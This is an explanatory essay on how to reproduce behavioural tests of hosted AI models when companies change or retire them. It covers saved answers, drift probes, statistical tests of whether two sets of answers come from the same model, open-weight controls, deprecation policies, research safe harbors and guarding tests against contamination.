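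*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how a missing record can make it harder to confirm which model was tested. In September 2025, and again a year later, Facchini had models decide whether to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The software did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025. For three of the four models, Facchini could later check this by comparing the amount of text sent with the companies' bills. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the fourth set of answers is the script that requested it. But the software had saved every prompt, and the files from the two years were identical, so Facchini could rule out a change in the prompt as the reason GPT-4.1's results changed.

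### What saved answers allow

Even after the company retires the model, anyone with the 30 saved conversations can regrade them, recalculate the failure rate or count something the group ignored, such as apologies. But the conversations can't show what the chatbot would have done after a fourth objection, in a seventh scenario or in the company's current app.

Testers should save the full text of every response, including those their software can't read. In Facchini's study, 251 of 248,400 responses broke the required one-line format. For one model, these disproportionately involved founders with minority names or less prestigious universities, so discarding them could have distorted the comparison. Facchini used the full text to recover every decision and to show that discarding the faulty responses would have made little difference.

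The judge's prompt belongs in the same archive. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* analysed a fixed set of preserved outputs and found that changing the judge's prompt could shift the conclusions. Testers can also publish a hash of the archive, a short code that changes if anyone edits a file. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the answers since the testers published the hash, but not that they saved every answer.

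### A small test to run later

A full repeat can be expensive, and a reader may first want to know whether the system has changed. *Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* (2026) proposes a cheap way to check. It argues that ICML, a major machine learning conference, should require a "drift-audit artifact" with any paper whose main claims rely on a hosted API. The artefact has three parts:

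- a few fixed probes, which are prompts whose answers should keep some checkable feature, such as a valid format or a refusal
- a record of the system's version and settings that software can read
- a script that reruns the probes and reports any differences

A research group could choose 20 short test requests and send each one ten times during the week of its study. A year later, a sceptical reader could send the same 200 requests before paying to repeat the full study. If the chatbot now answers requests that it used to refuse, the system has changed, and a different failure rate would be less surprising.

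Unchanged answers are weaker evidence, because a model can change in one respect and stay the same in another. In Facchini's study, GPT-4.1's preference for female founders hardly changed over the year, while its preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. Probes about gender alone would have missed that change. Some of the probes should therefore measure the behaviour the paper is about.

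The proposal predicts that these artefacts would make replications more stable and help researchers find out sooner why a result no longer holds. The second seems more likely to hold, since a script can detect a change but can't undo it. The script also stops working when the company shuts the model down.

### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

Answers vary by chance, so a reader who reruns the probes needs to know how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. Suppose nine of ten saved replies to an objection begin with "No", but only three of ten new replies do. The reader can split all 20 replies at random into two groups of ten, thousands of times. The groups' counts of "No" differ by at least six in only about 2% of the splits, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

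Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply this idea to whole answers. Their method scores the similarity of every pair of answers, for example by counting the positions where both have the same character. It then calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

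If two sets of answers come from the same model, the measured difference between them should be close to zero, and shuffling answers between the sets shows how large a difference could arise by chance. With an average of ten answers per prompt, a test of this kind had a median power of 77.4% to detect various alterations to a model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave detectably different answers from the weights Meta had released.

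Closed models have no public weights to use as a reference, which rules out methods such as the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). That method compares the API with a model that the tester can fully access. According to *DiFR* (2025), a typical run draws 100 answers from the tester's copy for each answer from the API. Gao and colleagues' test needs only two sets of answers, so answers from the original study can be the reference if the original testers saved several for each prompt.

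*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper test for regularly monitoring a model. The test requests a single token of output and compares the average log probabilities of the possible tokens over time, which is enough to detect very small changes to the model. It works only where the company reveals these probabilities, and OpenAI withholds them when a model is reasoning.

All these tests can miss changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried Gao and colleagues' method on models whose weights had been stored less precisely to save memory. For the smaller models, the method usually detected the change in about 5% of tests, which is also how often it raises a false alarm on an unaltered model. Changes are also harder to detect when a company sends only a fraction of requests to a different model. A test with a few hundred requests would probably have missed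 the fault that misdirected 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

The test can also give false alarms, because the same weights can give noticeably different answers on different serving software. Such a difference may matter as much as a new model to someone repeating a behavioural evaluation. But the test can't identify the cause, or show whether the change affects the behaviour under study.

Facchini compared the behaviour of the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. The model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. Taken together, the nine measured effects changed by more than chance would plausibly explain (*p* = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which treated the 36 founder names as the independent units and corrected for testing nine effects.

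This is decent evidence that something changed behind a supposedly fixed name, and a third run five weeks later closely matched the second. However, Facchini ran the test on only one day in 2025, so ordinary day-to-day variation could account for some of the difference. Other models varied considerably over shorter periods. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Collecting the reference answers over several days would make such comparisons more convincing.

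### Should testers use open-weight models instead?

Some researchers would rather avoid closed models altogether. In 2023, Anna Rogers argued that closed models should not become the standard baseline for new work. Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes her proposed rule that anything "not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline". The peer-review service ACL Rolling Review now tells reviewers not to ask for comparisons with closed models, though Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on them. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) urge psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting.

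The advice to use open-weight models is good when the model is only a tool. A researcher who needs software to sort interview answers may lose little by choosing a model that others can download. The same applies to LLM judges. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, points out that studies often use several closed judges, any of which a company may retire. An open-weight judge can grade a closed chatbot's answers, and later teams can keep using it.

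Researchers can't learn what ChatGPT tells people about chest pain or voting deadlines by testing an open-weight model. Hundreds of millions of people use closed products, so someone has to test those products even if the results soon go out of date. Michaelov and colleagues make an exception for such research but ask researchers to justify using a closed model explicitly.

Testers can also add an open-weight model as a control. Suppose the hypothetical group had run the same conversations on such a model, counted 15 failures in 30, and kept a copy of the weights. A second team then reruns both tests. If it also finds about 15 failures with the open-weight model but none with the chatbot, its scripts and grader probably work and the chatbot has probably changed. If both results are far from the originals, the team should first look for a mistake in its set-up.

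A control like this could have helped Maier and colleagues when they first rebuilt the sponsored-flight test. It wouldn't catch every fault, since some of their software's problems affected only certain models. The group also needs to record the software and hardware it used to run the open-weight model.

### What only the companies can provide

For tests of closed models, Michaelov and colleagues would like companies to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give some assurance that they do both. They knew of no company that did all three. In October 2026, Facchini compared what companies had promised with what they had done.

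| Company | Minimum notice before retiring a main model | What happened to models in Facchini's study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 got 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411 got 3 months |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash got 3.5 months; requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to version 3.8 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 will stay until at least September 2027 |
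| Together AI (hosts other companies' models) | 2–3 weeks | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026 |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no explanation for GPT-4.1's shorter period. Two GPT-4o snapshots also got three months' notice. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms.

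Fixed model names solve only part of the problem. Anthropic promises to keep the same model behind each name, but that promise doesn't cover its serving infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026, it relaunched Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Anyone repeating a refusal test would need to know that date as much as the model's name.

Change logs could supply such dates. OpenAI publishes one for its API, and its November 2026 entries include new products such as GPT-6 Cyber. Testers also need to know about smaller changes to existing models, so under the ICML proposal, companies would publish machine-readable logs and version labels that track changes in behaviour. Facchini wants every response to identify the model that produced it. That would expose many substitutions but not every change. Claude Fable 5.1's results shifted within five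 weeks while the model name in its responses stayed the same.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers. None gave outsiders enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system users were getting. Readers therefore can't tell whether a reassuring result still applies, whether it came from the company or from outside testers.

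Keeping old models available is harder because of the cost, which Anthropic says rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app, and to researchers and others who apply for API access. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to approve such requests liberally but doesn't promise to do the same for other models. OpenAI tells developers that they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model is shut down, but this will probably suit large customers better than a small group repeating a 30-conversation test.

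Researchers also need permission to repeat some tests. Repeating a jailbreak test can break a company's terms of service, so a second team may lose its account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has since written a standard promise that AI companies can adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research and to waive terms of service that would restrict such research.

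CyberScoop reports that the framework is voluntary and also covers researchers who study safety and unexpected behaviour. It could help researchers reproduce alarming results, which are often those that most need checking. But the promise covers only systems the company controls and research reported to it while its programme is active, so researchers would still have to check the terms before starting.

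### When publishing a test spoils it

Publishing every prompt makes a test easy to repeat, but a model later trained on those prompts may pass for that reason alone. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to avoid this. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most models had no public figures on how much test material was in their training data. Outsiders can't measure the overlap directly without access to that data.

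A frozen test set isn't enough to prevent contamination. *Strangers to Themselves* chose its methods on one part of its data and ran them once on another part. This guards against researchers adjusting a method until it fits the answers, but the questions came from public benchmarks that the models may already have seen.

Holding back some items offers better protection. The invented group could write 60 scenarios, publish a random 30 and keep the rest private. Suppose it later runs each scenario once on a new version of the chatbot, which fails in three of the public ones and 12 of the private ones. The random split should make the two sets about equally difficult, so chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Training on the public scenarios would be a likely explanation.

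The group has to send the private set to the company's servers to test the chatbot, so the set stays out of training data only if the company doesn't train on those requests. Readers also can't judge whether the private scenarios are fair or whether the group graded them correctly.

A trusted third party could check both. The group could give its private scenarios to an independent laboratory, which would run them with its own scripts, read the conversations and publish the counts. If a company cooperated, the laboratory might also get access to a retired snapshot. OpenAI and Anthropic have set some precedent for such access by giving models to government researchers looking for vulnerabilities.

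Third-party reruns cost more than publishing a file, and readers have to trust that the laboratory running them is competent and independent. A laboratory that also sells evaluations to AI companies, as Gray Swan does, has a conflict of interest. The group can reduce the need for trust by releasing the private scenarios and saved answers after a year or two and writing new scenarios for future tests. Other researchers could then check the old verdicts.

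When a program can generate the test, testers may be able to publish their method and still keep the test questions secret. Anyone can use Kutomanov's published method to create new word-replacement tasks that no model has seen. The six scenarios about pushback are harder to generate this way because someone still has to check that each new conversation is realistic and that the chatbot's first answer is right.
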